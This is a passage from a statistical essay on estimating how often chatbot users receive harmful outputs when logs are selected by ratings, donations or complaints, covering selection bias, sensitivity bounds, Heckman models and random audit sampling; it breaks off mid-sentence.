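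The ratio between two groups' rates therefore stays about the same if $k$ is the same in each. With $k = 3$, older users' observed rate is still about four times that of younger users. But if $k$ were 3 for younger users and 1 for older ones, the observed rates would be 0.60% and 0.80%, and most of the difference would disappear.

### What ratings can and can't reveal

Sharma and colleagues used a random sample to estimate that 0.076% of Claude conversations have severe reality distortion potential, so ratings did not influence the estimate. Their study of earlier months, however, relies on more than 500,000 rated interactions.

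Users' above-average approval of potentially disempowering conversations doesn't show whether the feedback as a whole contains too many of them, because $k$ also depends on how often users rate them at all. Suppose users approve 80% of the harmful conversations they rate and 70% of the harmless ones, and rate both kinds equally often. Then $k$ is 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 in a log of thumbs-up conversations, 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 in a log of thumbs-down ones, and exactly 1 in a log containing both. If users rated harmful conversations twice as often, all three values would double.

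Users also gave above-average approval to conversations in which they had visibly adopted a distorted belief, but not to those in which they regretted acting on advice. An analyst who studied only thumbs-down conversations would therefore find many cases of regret but underestimate how often users adopt distorted beliefs.

Anthropic could get a direct but approximate estimate of $k$ by dividing the odds of disempowerment potential in feedback from the last quarter of 2025 by the odds in the random sample, ideally separately for each subject. The random sample comes from December 2025, and Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to both datasets.

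The trend is harder to interpret. The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The six riskiest subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within them. A change in subjects therefore can't explain the whole increase, although a change in $k$ could.

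Suppose users at first rate 2% of harmful and harmless conversations alike, and half of their ratings of harmless conversations are about basic mistakes. If a new model stops making those mistakes, users will rate only 1% of harmless conversations but still 2% of harmful ones. $k$ then rises from 1 to 2, and the harm rate in the feedback nearly doubles, although the true rate hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that users may also have become more willing to disclose that they were vulnerable. They point out that the increase was gradual, which makes it unlikely that the new models were the only cause.

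In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft took one random sample of about 100,000 Bing Copilot conversations and another of 100,000 rated ones. They used the first for most of their analysis because the ratings might suffer from selection bias. They also found that work activities with more positive ratings tended to have higher completion rates, as judged by a language model, with a correlation above 0.75. This suggests that ratings can rank activities reasonably well, but the correlation would be the same if the ratings were all too high or too low by the same amount.

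Ratings can be very unrepresentative. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system in which 34% of ratings were positive, while a corrected estimate put the share of satisfactory interactions at 83%. If the corrected figure is right, dissatisfied users were more than nine times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating.

Their own method groups conversations by topic and reweights the topics to match all traffic. Its basic version assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating within a topic. Dropping this assumption makes the problem unsolvable without outside information. For example, suppose a topic has 10,000 conversations, with 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. All of the following would produce these counts:

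| True share unsatisfactory | Dissatisfied users who leave a rating | Satisfied users who leave a rating |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 6% | 10% | 0.43% |

Morandi and Viswanathan tested several statistical models on simulated feedback, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. Without outside information about response rates, every model missed the true share of satisfactory answers by 22 to 33 percentage points. With such information, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

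They argue that an operator can get the necessary information from the feedback itself, by looking at how often thumbs-up arrive and by how much thumbs-down outnumber them. The three rows above are a reason to doubt this, because those two figures are the same in all three. The operator needs to know what share of satisfied users and what share of dissatisfied users respond, and the counts don't show either.

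### How small a correlation is enough

Chooi explained the errors of an election survey with an identity that Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived. It also shows how misleading a large chat log can be. Treat the example service as a single group with a harm rate of 0.44%, a log of 100,000 of its 10 million users, and $k = 3$. The observed rate is 1.31%, an error of 0.87 percentage points. Meng's identity breaks this error down as follows:

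$$\underbrace{0.0087}_{\text{error}} \approx \underbrace{0.0132}_{\rho} \times \underbrace{9.95}_{\sqrt{(1-f)/f}} \times \underbrace{0.0662}_{\sigma}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between harm and being in the log, $f$ is the fraction of users logged (0.01), and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of harm. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} \approx 58$$

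The log of 100,000 users is therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 58. The correlation is only 0.013, but that is about 42 times the typical chance correlation in a random sample from this population, which is 0.0003. Logging a million users with the same $k$ would raise the correlation to 0.044 and leave the effective sample size at 58.

Correlations involving rare events are hard to judge by eye. If the log contained no harmed users, $\rho$ would be only −0.0067. The effective sample size would be about 226, so by this measure a log that misses every harmed user is better than one that triples the rate. This is because the measure depends on the squared error in percentage points, and an underestimate of a rare harm can't be off by more than the true rate, which is small. $k$ therefore usually describes the problem more clearly.

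As Meng points out, nobody can estimate $\rho$ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has been recorded. An analyst needs some information about the people missing from it.

### The vaccination surveys

Health authorities counted COVID-19 vaccine doses, so researchers could check survey estimates against official figures. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley and colleagues (2021) did this for two large surveys, one run through Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week and one run by the Census Bureau with about 75,000. By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, which made it about as accurate as a random sample of 10 people. Both surveys weighted respondents by demographics, but this did not remove the error.

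The selection ratio need not be large to produce such an error. If the true share was between 50% and 60%, vaccinated people were only a little over twice as likely as unvaccinated people to be in the sample. A $k$ of 2 at the example service would turn 0.44% into 0.87%.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, replied in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but say they designed it to detect changes and compare places. It ranked the American states poorly in late March 2021, when vaccination rates were similar everywhere, but by early May its rank correlation with official figures had reached 0.8. They calculate that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match even the poor March ranking.

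They also show that the error can grow while people's willingness to respond stays the same. In their model, half of adults answer the survey 2% of the time and the other half 0.5% of the time, and the first half are twice as likely to be vaccinated. The survey then overstates vaccination by a fifth at every stage. It estimates 36% when the true rate is 30%, and 72% when the true rate is 60%, so the error doubles from 6 to 12 points. Meng's correlation rises too.

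This partly reconciles the two sides. Bradley and colleagues had objected that the surveys exaggerated the speed of vaccination as well as its level, and the model predicts both errors. A stable bias preserves the direction of a trend but not its size in percentage points. For a rare harm with a constant $k$, the relative change in the logged rate is about right. If the true rate halves, the logged rate also roughly halves, but its fall in percentage points is about $k$ times the true fall.

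*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compares how accurately surveys estimated vaccination rates and weekly changes in those rates. India's version of the Facebook survey had about 25,000 responses a week and typically overestimated the vaccination rate by 39 percentage points, so its estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of 2 people. Its estimate of the change from one week to the next was as accurate as one from a random sample of about 1,900. For the American survey, the equivalent sample sizes were 15 for the rate and about 10,000 for the weekly change.

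Assuming a stable bias is less justified for chat logs, because a new model, a redesigned rating button or a news story about chatbot delusions could change $k$ within days. Even in vaccination surveys, the direction of the error varied. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official figures. Seven of the eight that began in the first half of 2021 underestimated vaccination, but most of the later ones overestimated it. Differences in the surveys' methods may explain part of this reversal.

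Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that Meng's identity assumes every recorded answer is correct, so an analyst who applies it to a survey's total error will mistake false answers for selection. This objection applies directly to chatbots, because a judge's false positives can also be mistaken for selection. The judge described earlier flags 1.39% of the example service's users, while the true rate is 0.44%. Anyone who treated every flag as correct would conclude that $k$ was about 3.2, even in a random sample.

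### Checking whether harm affected selection

The simplest check is to list, in time order, the steps by which a conversation enters the log. A step completed before the chatbot's first reply, such as WildChat's consent notices, can't be a reaction to that reply. Ratings, links and deletions always come afterwards, as do most donations, since people usually decide to donate after months or years of use.

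A provider can also compare the log with all its traffic, using a measure available for every user. If $k$ is 3 and the true rate is 0.44%, the same judge would flag 2.16% of logged users and 1.39% of all users. The odds ratio is about 1.6, well below 3, because false flags hide much of the difference. They make up nearly half of the flags in the log and more than 70% of those among all users. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to both shares gives 1.31% and 0.44%, with an odds ratio of 3. The correction works only if the judge is equally accurate inside and outside the log. Equal shares of flags would also give little reassurance about harms that the judge usually misses.

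Researchers who recruit donors can send reminders to a random half of the people they invite, then compare the harm rates among donors in the two halves. Suppose that 3% of harmed users and 1% of unharmed users donate without a reminder, and 6% and 4% do with one. Then $k$ falls from 3 to 1.5, and the harm rate among donors falls from 1.31% to 0.66%. Such a difference would show that willingness to donate is related to harm. Finding no difference would prove little, because a reminder that doubled donations among both harmed and unharmed users would leave $k$ at 3. The experiment also needs many thousands of donors to detect a change in such a low rate.

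### Weighting by what happened after the reply

Weighting can correct for selection driven by the outcome if the analyst has a variable that explains that selection. According to Kawano and colleagues, an adjustment can succeed if its variables account for who enters the sample, or if they predict the outcome so well that what they leave unexplained is unrelated to entry. A conversation's length, rating or safety score may meet either condition, even though the chatbot's reply influences all three.

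Suppose the example service's provider runs the judge on all 10 million users, then keeps a random half of the users the judge flags and a random 1% of the rest. Suppose also that reviewers correctly label everyone in the resulting log.

| | All users | Logged users | Harm rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 139,160 | 69,580 | 28.5% |
| Not flagged | 9,860,840 | 98,608 | 0.045% |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 168,188 | 11.8% |

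The raw rate is 27 times too high, and $k$ is about 30. But within each row, harmed and unharmed users had the same chance of entering the log. Weighting the rows by their share of all users gives 0.0139 × 28.5% + 0.9861 × 0.045% = 0.44%. The judge's mistakes cause no bias here, because its flags only define the rows.

The provider must know the variable for every user or conversation in the target population, and the log must include some from every cell. A log of only rated conversations fails the second requirement because it has none from the largest cell, unrated conversations. Outsiders usually can't meet the first because providers don't publish how many of their conversations are long or flagged.

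Weighting by length often removes only part of the bias. People deciding whether to share a conversation may consider how strange the replies are as well as how long it is. So among conversations of equal length, those with harmful outputs could still be more likely to become public.

Weighting by length can even make a correct estimate wrong. Suppose one user in ten is an enthusiast, who always has long conversations and is five times as likely as other users to enter the log. Suppose also that harmful replies always lead to long conversations, but that enthusiasts receive them no more often than anyone else. Harmed and unharmed users then have the same overall chance of entering the log, so the raw rate of 0.44% is correct. But among users with long conversations, all the unharmed ones are enthusiasts, while only a tenth of the harmed ones are. Within that cell $k$ is 0.28, and weighting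 by length lowers the estimate to 0.13%.

An analyst should weight by a variable measured during or after the study week only if there is good reason to think it determined who was logged, for example because the provider's logging rules used it. Otherwise, measures of activity from before the study week are safer.

### When the analyst also has to guess ages

Outcome-driven selection and errors in guessed ages can both result from harmful replies changing how many messages a person sends. Zaman and Garimella's model typically needed most of a person's messages to settle on the right age. A harmful reply that keeps someone talking could make that person both more likely to enter the log and easier to classify, and one that drives someone away could do the opposite.

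The table combines the two problems at the example service. In every column, the model classifies half of the unharmed older users and a tenth of the younger users as older. Only $k$ and the share of harmed older users classified as older vary.

| | No effect on length | Harm lengthens histories | Harm shortens histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Harmed older users recognised | 50% | 80% | 30% |
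| Estimate with true ages | 0.44% | 1.30% | 0.15% |
| Guessed ages, plain reweighting | 0.31% | 1.06% | 0.09% |
| Guessed ages, matrix correction assuming 50% | 0.44% | 1.86% | 0.10% |

The two errors in the middle column roughly multiply. Selection triples the estimate, and the matrix correction adds more than 40% because it treats the well-recognised harmed users as evidence of many others that the model missed. Plain reweighting comes closer to the truth only because the mislabelled ages offset part of the selection error.

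This problem would be hard to detect with a random validation set. Harmed users make up only 2.4% of the older users in that log, so the model would correctly classify 51% of older users as older, almost the same as the assumed 50%.

The analyst can make the age guesses more comparable by giving the model the same number of messages from every user, all sent before the study week. If this made the model equally accurate for harmed and unharmed users, the matrix correction would work as intended, and the estimate in the middle column would fall from 1.86% to 1.30%. The rest of the error comes from selection, so better age guesses can't remove it.

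## Bounding the error that reweighting leaves

An analyst can work out which harm rates are compatible with the data even if harm may have affected who entered the log, but almost every rate is compatible unless the analyst makes an assumption about selection.

### Worst-case bounds

The econometrician Charles Manski starts such problems by supposing that the missing people could have any outcome. The example service's log contains 260 harmed users. The true rate is 0.003% (260 in 10 million) if none of the 9.9 million unlogged users was harmed, and 99% if all of them were. Every rate in between fits the log equally well, so only further assumptions can narrow the range.

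When the labels are correct, the width of the range equals the share of users missing from the log. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied the same reasoning to infections in Illinois, New York and Italy, where health authorities had tested less than 2% of people by early April 2020. In all three places the range was more than 98 percentage points wide. Worst-case bounds are more useful to a provider whose logs cover nearly all its users. If the logs excluded 5% of users and the provider found harm among 0.36% of the rest, the true rate would lie between 0.34% and 5.3%.

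An assumption about the direction of selection can narrow the bounds considerably. Authorities mostly tested people who had symptoms or known contact with an infected person, so Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. Together with an assumption about the tests' accuracy, this narrowed the range of possible infection rates in Illinois to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

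For a chat log, the matching assumption is that the selection ratio $k$ is at least 1 in every cell, meaning that the log doesn't under-represent harmed users. The reweighted estimate of 0.44% is then an upper limit, and the range runs from 0.003% to 0.44%. If $k$ is at most 1 in every cell, the estimate is a lower limit and the range runs from 0.44% to 99%, so a log that under-represents harmed users can't rule out a high rate.

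In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, Stoye (2020) objects to Manski and Molinari's assumption about accuracy, that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected. Under that assumption, their upper limit could never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. Stoye instead puts limits on the test's sensitivity, because these don't presuppose how common the infection is. An analyst who assumes that up to 1% of the users a judge didn't flag were harmed has the same problem, since the upper limit then can't fall below 1%, whatever the logs contain.

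### Sensitivity analysis on k

Stoye also limits how much more likely infected people are to be tested, which is close to putting a range on $k$. If $q$ is the harm rate among logged users in a cell, after any correction for the judge's errors, then

$$\text{true rate in the cell} = \frac{q}{q + k(1-q)}$$

The analyst applies this to each cell, averages the results by the population shares, and repeats the calculation for several values of $k$.

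| $k$ | True rate at the example service | Affected users |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.30% | 130,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.87% | 87,000 |
| 1 | 0.44% | 44,000 |
| 2 | 0.22% | 22,000 |
| 3 | 0.15% | 15,000 |

If the analyst knows only that $k$ is between 1/3 and 3, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.15% to 1.30%. This holds even if $k$ differs between younger and older users, as long as both values stay within those limits. The range is about eight times as wide as the sampling interval of 0.37% to 0.51%. Allowing for sampling error as well widens the range to roughly 0.12% to 1.5%.

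A *tipping point* is the value of $k$ at which a conclusion changes. Suppose a regulator will act if more than 1% of users receive a harmful output in a week. The reweighted estimate is 0.44%, so the true rate exceeds 1% only if harmed users are less than about 0.44 times as likely to be logged as unharmed users of the same age. The regulator can then judge whether selection that strong is plausible without choosing a single value of $k$. If the estimate is instead set to the upper end of its sampling interval, the tipping point is about 0.5.

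Comparisons between groups have tipping points too. Older users' logged rate is four times that of younger users, and the difference would disappear only if $k$ were four times as high for older users as for younger users. If $k$ could be anywhere from 1/3 to 3 in each group independently, $k$ could be nine times as high for older users, so the difference would not be certain.

### Where a range for k can come from

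According to *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias*, which deals with health research, analysts take such values either from subjective guesses or from studies of similar populations. In the earlier examples, which offer a starting point, the selection ratio was about 0.6 for Republicans in the 2020 election survey, a little over 2 for vaccinated people in the Facebook survey, and apparently more than 9 for dissatisfied users rating one AI system.

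None of these ratios measures selection by harm from a chatbot, but they suggest that how a log was collected matters more than its size. A range of 1/3 to 3 seems cautious for conversations that a service recorded automatically after users consented at the start. It would be too narrow for a log of ratings or complaints, where harm may be the reason a conversation was included.

Researchers who survey people before asking for their logs can also compare those who donate with those who decline. If people in distress are 1.5 times as likely to donate, a $k$ near 1.5 becomes more plausible and a $k$ near 10 less so. But this comparison doesn't put an upper bound on $k$, because receiving a harmful reply could affect donation more strongly than anything measured in the survey.

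### Indices of selection bias

Little, Andridge and colleagues developed a different kind of sensitivity analysis, which uses the observable bias in users' attributes to gauge the bias in the outcome. *Indices of non-ignorable selection bias for proportions estimated from non-probability samples* (2019) adapts it to yes-or-no outcomes. The calculation for a harm rate has five steps.

1. Use the log to fit a regression that predicts harm from attributes such as age and country, and calculate each user's predicted score. This score is called the *proxy*.

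2. Calculate the proxy's correlation with harm among logged users, $\rho$. The model imagines a continuous level of risk behind the outcome, with harm occurring above a threshold, and $\rho$ is the correlation with that risk. For age at the example service, it is only about 0.14.

3. Compare the average proxy among logged and unlogged users, in standard deviations. This difference, $d$, requires only population figures for the attributes. In the example it is 1.01, because the log contains too few older users.

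4. Choose a number $\phi$ between 0 and 1. At 0, selection depends only on the proxy, so it is ignorable once the attributes are known. At 1, it depends only on the underlying risk of harm.

5. Estimate the unlogged users' average risk by adding the following shift to the logged users' average, adjust the spread of risk in a similar way, and convert the result to a harm rate:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\phi + (1-\phi)\rho}{\phi\rho + (1-\phi)} \times d$$

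The index is the log's raw rate minus the resulting estimate for the whole population. Since the analyst cannot determine $\phi$ from the log, they report the results for $\phi = 0$, $0.5$ and $1$.

The fraction in the formula equals $\rho$ when $\phi$ is 0 and $1/\rho$ when $\phi$ is 1. These values are close together when the proxy is strong, but with a correlation of 0.14 they are 0.14 and 7.2. The example service's estimated harm rate is therefore 0.45% at $\phi = 0$, about 14% at $\phi = 0.5$ and about 68% at $\phi = 1$. This range is hardly more informative than the worst-case bounds. *Validating an Index of Selection Bias for Proportions in Non-Probability Samples* (Hammon and Zinn, 2025) reports that the index's developers recommend a correlation of at least 0.3 or 0.4. Demographics may often be more weakly correlated than this with chatbot harms. In the study of health advice, for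 example, age accounted for less than 2% of the variation in risk.

In the example, a $\phi$ of 0.5 implies that harmed users were about 60 times less likely to be logged, so it is not a neutral compromise. Yiadom and Andridge (2024), in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model*, show how to calculate the strength of selection that $\phi$ implies, and find that the same value means more severe selection when the proxy is weak. They applied this to a US Census Bureau survey in which 18% of respondents had no score for anxiety and depression. Setting $\phi$ to 1 implied that three-quarters of the people with the worst possible score had skipped the questions. They considered this unrealistic and suggested 0.75 as a ceiling. At the example service, a $\phi$ of 0.18 already gives a harm rate of 1.3%, the same as a $k$ of 1/3. An analyst with such a weak proxy may as well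 choose a range for $k$ directly.

The index has worked well where demographics predict the outcome better. Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates*, applied it to the Facebook and Census Bureau surveys that had overestimated vaccination. The proxy combined age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, and its correlation with vaccination rose from about 0.25 to just over 0.5 as vaccines became widely available. The model's intervals contained the official figure in every period, while the surveys' own intervals contained it only twice. For reluctance to be vaccinated, which has no official figure, the model's intervals were typically 30 to 40 points wide.

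Hammon and Zinn tested the index on an artificial sample. They treated 10,963 respondents to a German survey as a population, then kept only the 3,381 who used the internet privately and were strongly interested in politics. The range between $\phi = 0$ and $\phi = 1$ contained the true error for eight of ten characteristics. The exceptions were being Catholic and having children, even though the proxy for having children was one of the strongest.

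In both failures, the proxy and the characteristic affected selection in opposite directions, which the model rules out. This could easily happen with a chat log. The example service's log has too few older users, who face more harm, so the index implies that harmed users are also under-represented. If harmed users of every age were more likely to be logged, as in a collection of complaints, every value of $\phi$ would move the estimate away from the truth. The second problem in the German data was that parents' predicted scores barely differed between the sample and the rest of the population. When $d$ is close to zero, the index shows almost no bias whatever $\phi$ is, so a log with the right mix of ages would seem unbiased even if $k$ were 3.

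### Heckman models and donated companion chats

A *Heckman selection model* estimates the effect of selection from the data instead of assuming a range for it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used one for donated chat logs in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and offered an extra $20 to anyone who also donated conversations, but only 237 did. The study examined how using chatbots for companionship relates to well-being, but anyone estimating a harm rate from these logs would face the same selection problem.

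The model has two equations. The *selection equation* predicts who donates, and the *outcome equation* predicts the quantity of interest:

$$\text{donates if } Z\gamma + u > 0 \qquad\qquad Y = X\beta + e$$

$Z$ and $X$ are the measured characteristics, and $u$ and $e$ are everything unmeasured that affects donation and the outcome. If $u$ and $e$ are correlated, donors differ from other people with the same characteristics. Heckman assumed that both follow a normal distribution and showed that, among donors,

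$$\text{average } Y = X\beta + c\,\lambda(Z\gamma), \qquad \lambda(z) = \frac{\text{normal density at } z}{\text{normal probability below } z}$$

The term $\lambda$, the *inverse Mills ratio*, is largest for donors whose characteristics made them unlikely to donate. Unmeasured factors must have led these people to donate, so if their outcomes are also unusual, the model attributes the difference to selection. The coefficient $c$ measures the strength of this selection effect, and a value of zero means donation is ignorable.

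To separate $\lambda$ from the ordinary effects of $X$, the selection equation needs at least one variable that affects donation but has no direct effect on the outcome. *Using instruments for selection to adjust for selection bias in Mendelian randomization* explains that leaving such a variable out of the outcome equation avoids two nearly identical terms in the regression. Zhang and colleagues' selection equation used how long people had been on Character.AI, their gender, their age and whether they were single. All four also appear in the equation for well-being, so the model has no such variable, and only the slight curvature of $\lambda$ identifies $c$. As the chance of donating rises from 10% to 40%, $\lambda$ falls from 1.75 to 0.97 and never differs from a straight line by more than about 0.02.

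In the model based on all 1,131 survey responses, the 95% interval for the intercept, which sets the overall level of well-being, ran from 4.31 to 4.83. In the Heckman model based on donated chats, it ran from 0.61 to 6.71, about twelve times as wide. The smaller sample would explain only about a doubling. The negative association between companionship use and well-being was estimated much more precisely, with a coefficient of −0.27 and an interval from −0.46 to −0.09. An uncertain intercept is acceptable in a study of associations but not in an estimate of a harm rate, because an unknown $k$ mainly changes the overall level.

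The selection equation also omits variables that Zhang and colleagues knew were related to donation. Their supplementary information reports a fuller regression, in which people who disclosed more about themselves to chatbots were more likely to donate, while intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely. (The accompanying text describes donors as more intensive users, but the table gives the opposite sign.) These patterns could bias an estimated harm rate in either direction, because people who disclose more may have more conversations about distress, while intensive users have more chances to receive a harmful reply.

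Everyone in the survey reported their well-being, so Zhang and colleagues could test their model by estimating the average for all 1,131 people from the donors' answers alone. They could not run this test on the contents of the chats. Donors also chose which conversations to share, and a model of who donates can't correct for the conversations they held back.

A better design would offer randomly chosen payments for donating. The amount should affect whether people donate but can't have affected what a chatbot told them earlier. If few people donated, the estimate would still depend on the assumed normal distribution. In the earlier example of random reminders, the version of Heckman's model for yes-or-no outcomes can match the donation rates and the donors' harm rates exactly, but it then estimates a harm rate below 0.1% for all users, when the true rate is 0.44%.

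Health researchers have found these selection models unstable. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* applied them to national surveys in seven African countries in which some people had declined HIV testing. Weighting by known characteristics changed the estimates little in most countries, while the selection models raised several of them. But when the researchers restricted the analysis to people who had completed an interview, the direction and size of the estimated bias were inconsistent with the main results.

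### Estimating something already known

An analyst can use the same log and weights to estimate a quantity that the provider publishes. This quantity must not be one of the attributes used to calculate the weights, because the weighted log matches the published figures for those automatically. In the earlier raking example, 20% of the service's users pay for a subscription. Weighting the log by age alone would give an estimate of 36%, so paying users must have been more likely to enter the log than non-paying users of the same age.

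Despite this failure, the estimated harm rate of 0.44% is correct if paying and non-paying users of the same age receive harmful outputs equally often. But the analyst should add subscription plan to the cells and see whether the estimate changes.

Even if the test shows that the weights work for subscriptions, they may not work for harm. In Hammon and Zinn's German sample, before any adjustment, the share of people with children was off by only 1.2 percentage points, but the share earning more than €1,500 a month was off by 17.9 points. Checking only the first share would have made the sample look nearly representative.

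The test is more persuasive when the known quantity is closely related to harm. A provider might publish the proportion of users who discuss medical conditions or receive a crisis-helpline message. Even if the reweighted estimate closely matched the true proportion of users who ask about suicide, people who received a bad answer might still have been less likely to share it.

### Comparing logs with opposite selection

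Two logs can bracket the true rate if harmed users are over-represented in one and under-represented in the other. Suppose that $k$ is 3 in a log of complaints about the example service and 1/3 in a log of conversations that users chose to publish. After weighting by age, the first log gives an estimate of 1.30% and the second 0.15%, and the true rate lies between them. To use these bounds, the analyst only needs to know that $k$ is above 1 in every cell of the first log and below 1 in every cell of the second. The analyst can infer from the gap between the estimates that the two values of $k$ differ by a factor of nine, but can't infer either value.

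The analyst has to argue the direction of each log's error separately for each harm, because users may complain about a reply that insults them but publish one that flatters their delusions, which would reverse the roles of the two logs. The logs must also cover the same model, period and target population, and the analyst must label them with the same rubric and judge.

If the two estimates agree, the logs have similar values of $k$, but those values need not be close to 1. Both logs could miss people who deleted upsetting conversations or stopped using the service. If $k = 1/2$ in each, both logs of the example service would give about 0.22%, half the true rate. Agreement is therefore more reassuring when the analyst has good reason to expect the two logs to be biased in opposite directions.

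### Varying the cells

The last check is to repeat the reweighting with different attributes or finer divisions of the same ones. If adding subscription plan or prior use changes the estimate substantially, the original cells probably missed something that affects both harm and selection into the sample. The estimate can also change by chance when cells contain few logs, so the analyst should compare each change with its standard error. The analyst should also avoid adding variables that the chatbot's replies may have influenced.

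An estimate that stays the same doesn't depend much on which of those attributes are used. It may still be far from the truth, because finer cells can't correct a selection ratio that is the same in every cell.

*Doubly robust* estimators have the same limitation. Kawano and colleagues describe these estimators, which combine a model of who enters the sample with a model of the outcome and give the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. But both models use only the measured attributes. If harm itself affects who is logged, the selection model omits that cause and the outcome model estimates harm rates from a distorted sample, so both can be wrong at once.

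## Adding a random sample with known probabilities

Reanalysing a log can't show how much harm affected users' chances of being in it. A provider can avoid this problem by drawing users at random from its own records and checking what outputs they received. Harmed and unharmed users have the same chance of being included in this *random audit sample*, so the selection ratio $k$ is 1 by design.

Suppose the example service draws a random sample of 20,000 of its 10 million weekly users and correctly labels every reply they received. It would find about 88 harmed users, or 0.44%, with a 95% interval from 0.35% to 0.53%. The sample is a fifth the size of the log, and the analyst doesn't need to know or guess anyone's age. Weighting the sample by users' true ages would narrow the interval by only about a thousandth.

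Random sampling removes selection error but not labelling error. If a judge does the labelling, the analyst still needs the Rogan–Gladen correction or human checks. With the judge described earlier, people would have to check about 280 flagged users.

The estimate's relative precision depends almost entirely on how many harmed users the sample contains. A margin of error equal to a quarter of the rate requires about 61 harmed users. Finding that many takes a random sample of 14,000 users if the rate is 0.44%, but more than 600,000 if it is 0.01%.

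### Labelling high-risk users more often

A provider can get more from each label by first running a cheap classifier on everyone, then labelling a larger share of the users with high scores. Each labelled user $i$ counts for $1/\pi_i$ users, where $\pi_i$ is the user's chance of being labelled. If $y_i$ is 1 for a harmed user and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the total number of users, then

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

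Suppose the top-scoring 1% of the example service's users include 33,000 of the 44,000 harmed users, and the provider can afford 10,000 labels.

| | Top-scoring 1% | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Harmed users | 33,000 | 11,000 |
| Users labelled | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Users each label represents | 100 | 1,100 |
| Harmed users found, on average | 330 | 10 |
| Estimated harmed users | 33,000 | 11,000 |

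The standard error is 0.038 percentage points, compared with 0.066 for 10,000 users drawn with equal chances. A simple random sample would need about 30,600 labels to reach the same standard error.

The group with little harm gets most of the labels because it is so large, yet it still contributes 85% of the variance. Each harmed user found there adds 1,100 people, or 0.011 percentage points, to the estimate. If we skipped this group, the estimate would be 0.33%, and we could not tell from the data that a quarter of the harmed users were missing.

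Labelling only a few low-scoring users is almost as bad. If the provider labelled 9,900 users in the top group and 100 in the rest, it would have a 90% chance of finding no harm among the 100. The usual formula would then give a very narrow and wrong interval of about 0.32% to 0.34%. If one of the 100 had been harmed, that person would represent 99,000 users and raise the estimate to 1.32%.

Labelling errors also matter most in the low-scoring group. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of unharmed users would produce about 90 false flags among the 9,000, adding almost one percentage point to the estimate. Human reviewers should therefore check every flag in that group.

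Pinterest uses this kind of sampling every day. Dobi and colleagues set each post's chance of selection in proportion to its views multiplied by its risk score, and add a small constant to the score so that every post has some chance of selection. Posts without a score get a substitute value, such as the day's median score. Using the scores made the share of violating posts in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone, depending on the policy.

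In their simulation, using the scores with 10,000 labels narrowed the interval by 46%. Raising the scores to the fourth power, which concentrates the labels on far fewer posts, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the unchanged scores. A classifier that had become much less accurate widened the interval by 63% but caused almost no bias.

Pinterest measures the share of views that go to violating posts. Dobi and colleagues leave measuring the share of users who see at least one such post to future work, so a chatbot provider that wants a user rate has to adapt the method. It could score each user by the riskiest reply they received that week, sample users with probabilities based on that score, and then examine all of their conversations. If only one of a user's ten conversations contained a harmful reply, an annotator who read two at random would miss it 80% of the time.

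### Combining the random sample with the log

A provider with a large, skewed log and a small random sample can use both, but the log adds less than its size suggests.

**Estimating $k$.** Suppose harmed users were three times as likely as other users to enter the example service's log. Weighting the log by age then gives an estimate that 1.30% of users were harmed, while the random sample of 20,000 gives 0.44%. Comparing the two estimates gives a $k$ of about 3, with an interval from roughly 2.4 to 3.8. Correcting the log with this $k$ only reproduces the random sample's 0.44%, so the estimate for that week is no more precise.

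The provider can reuse the estimated $k$ in other weeks. If the log's weighted rate fell to 0.90% a month later, the true rate would be about 0.3%, give or take 0.1 percentage points. This assumes that $k$ has stayed the same, so the provider should draw a new random sample after releasing a new model or changing how conversations enter the log.

**Averaging the two estimates.** *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (Sen and Lahiri, 2024) compares two ways to average estimates from a random sample and a skewed one. The older method gives the skewed sample less weight the more biased it is. In this example, the log would get a weight of 0.3%. Sen and Lahiri's method subtracts the bias before averaging, so it requires a figure for the bias from historical data or expert knowledge. If an analyst instead used the difference between the two samples' estimates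 as the bias, subtracting it would make the log's estimate equal to the random sample's, and averaging them would add no information.

**Prediction-powered inference.** This method, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, combines a model's predictions for everyone with correct labels for a few. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, write the estimate as

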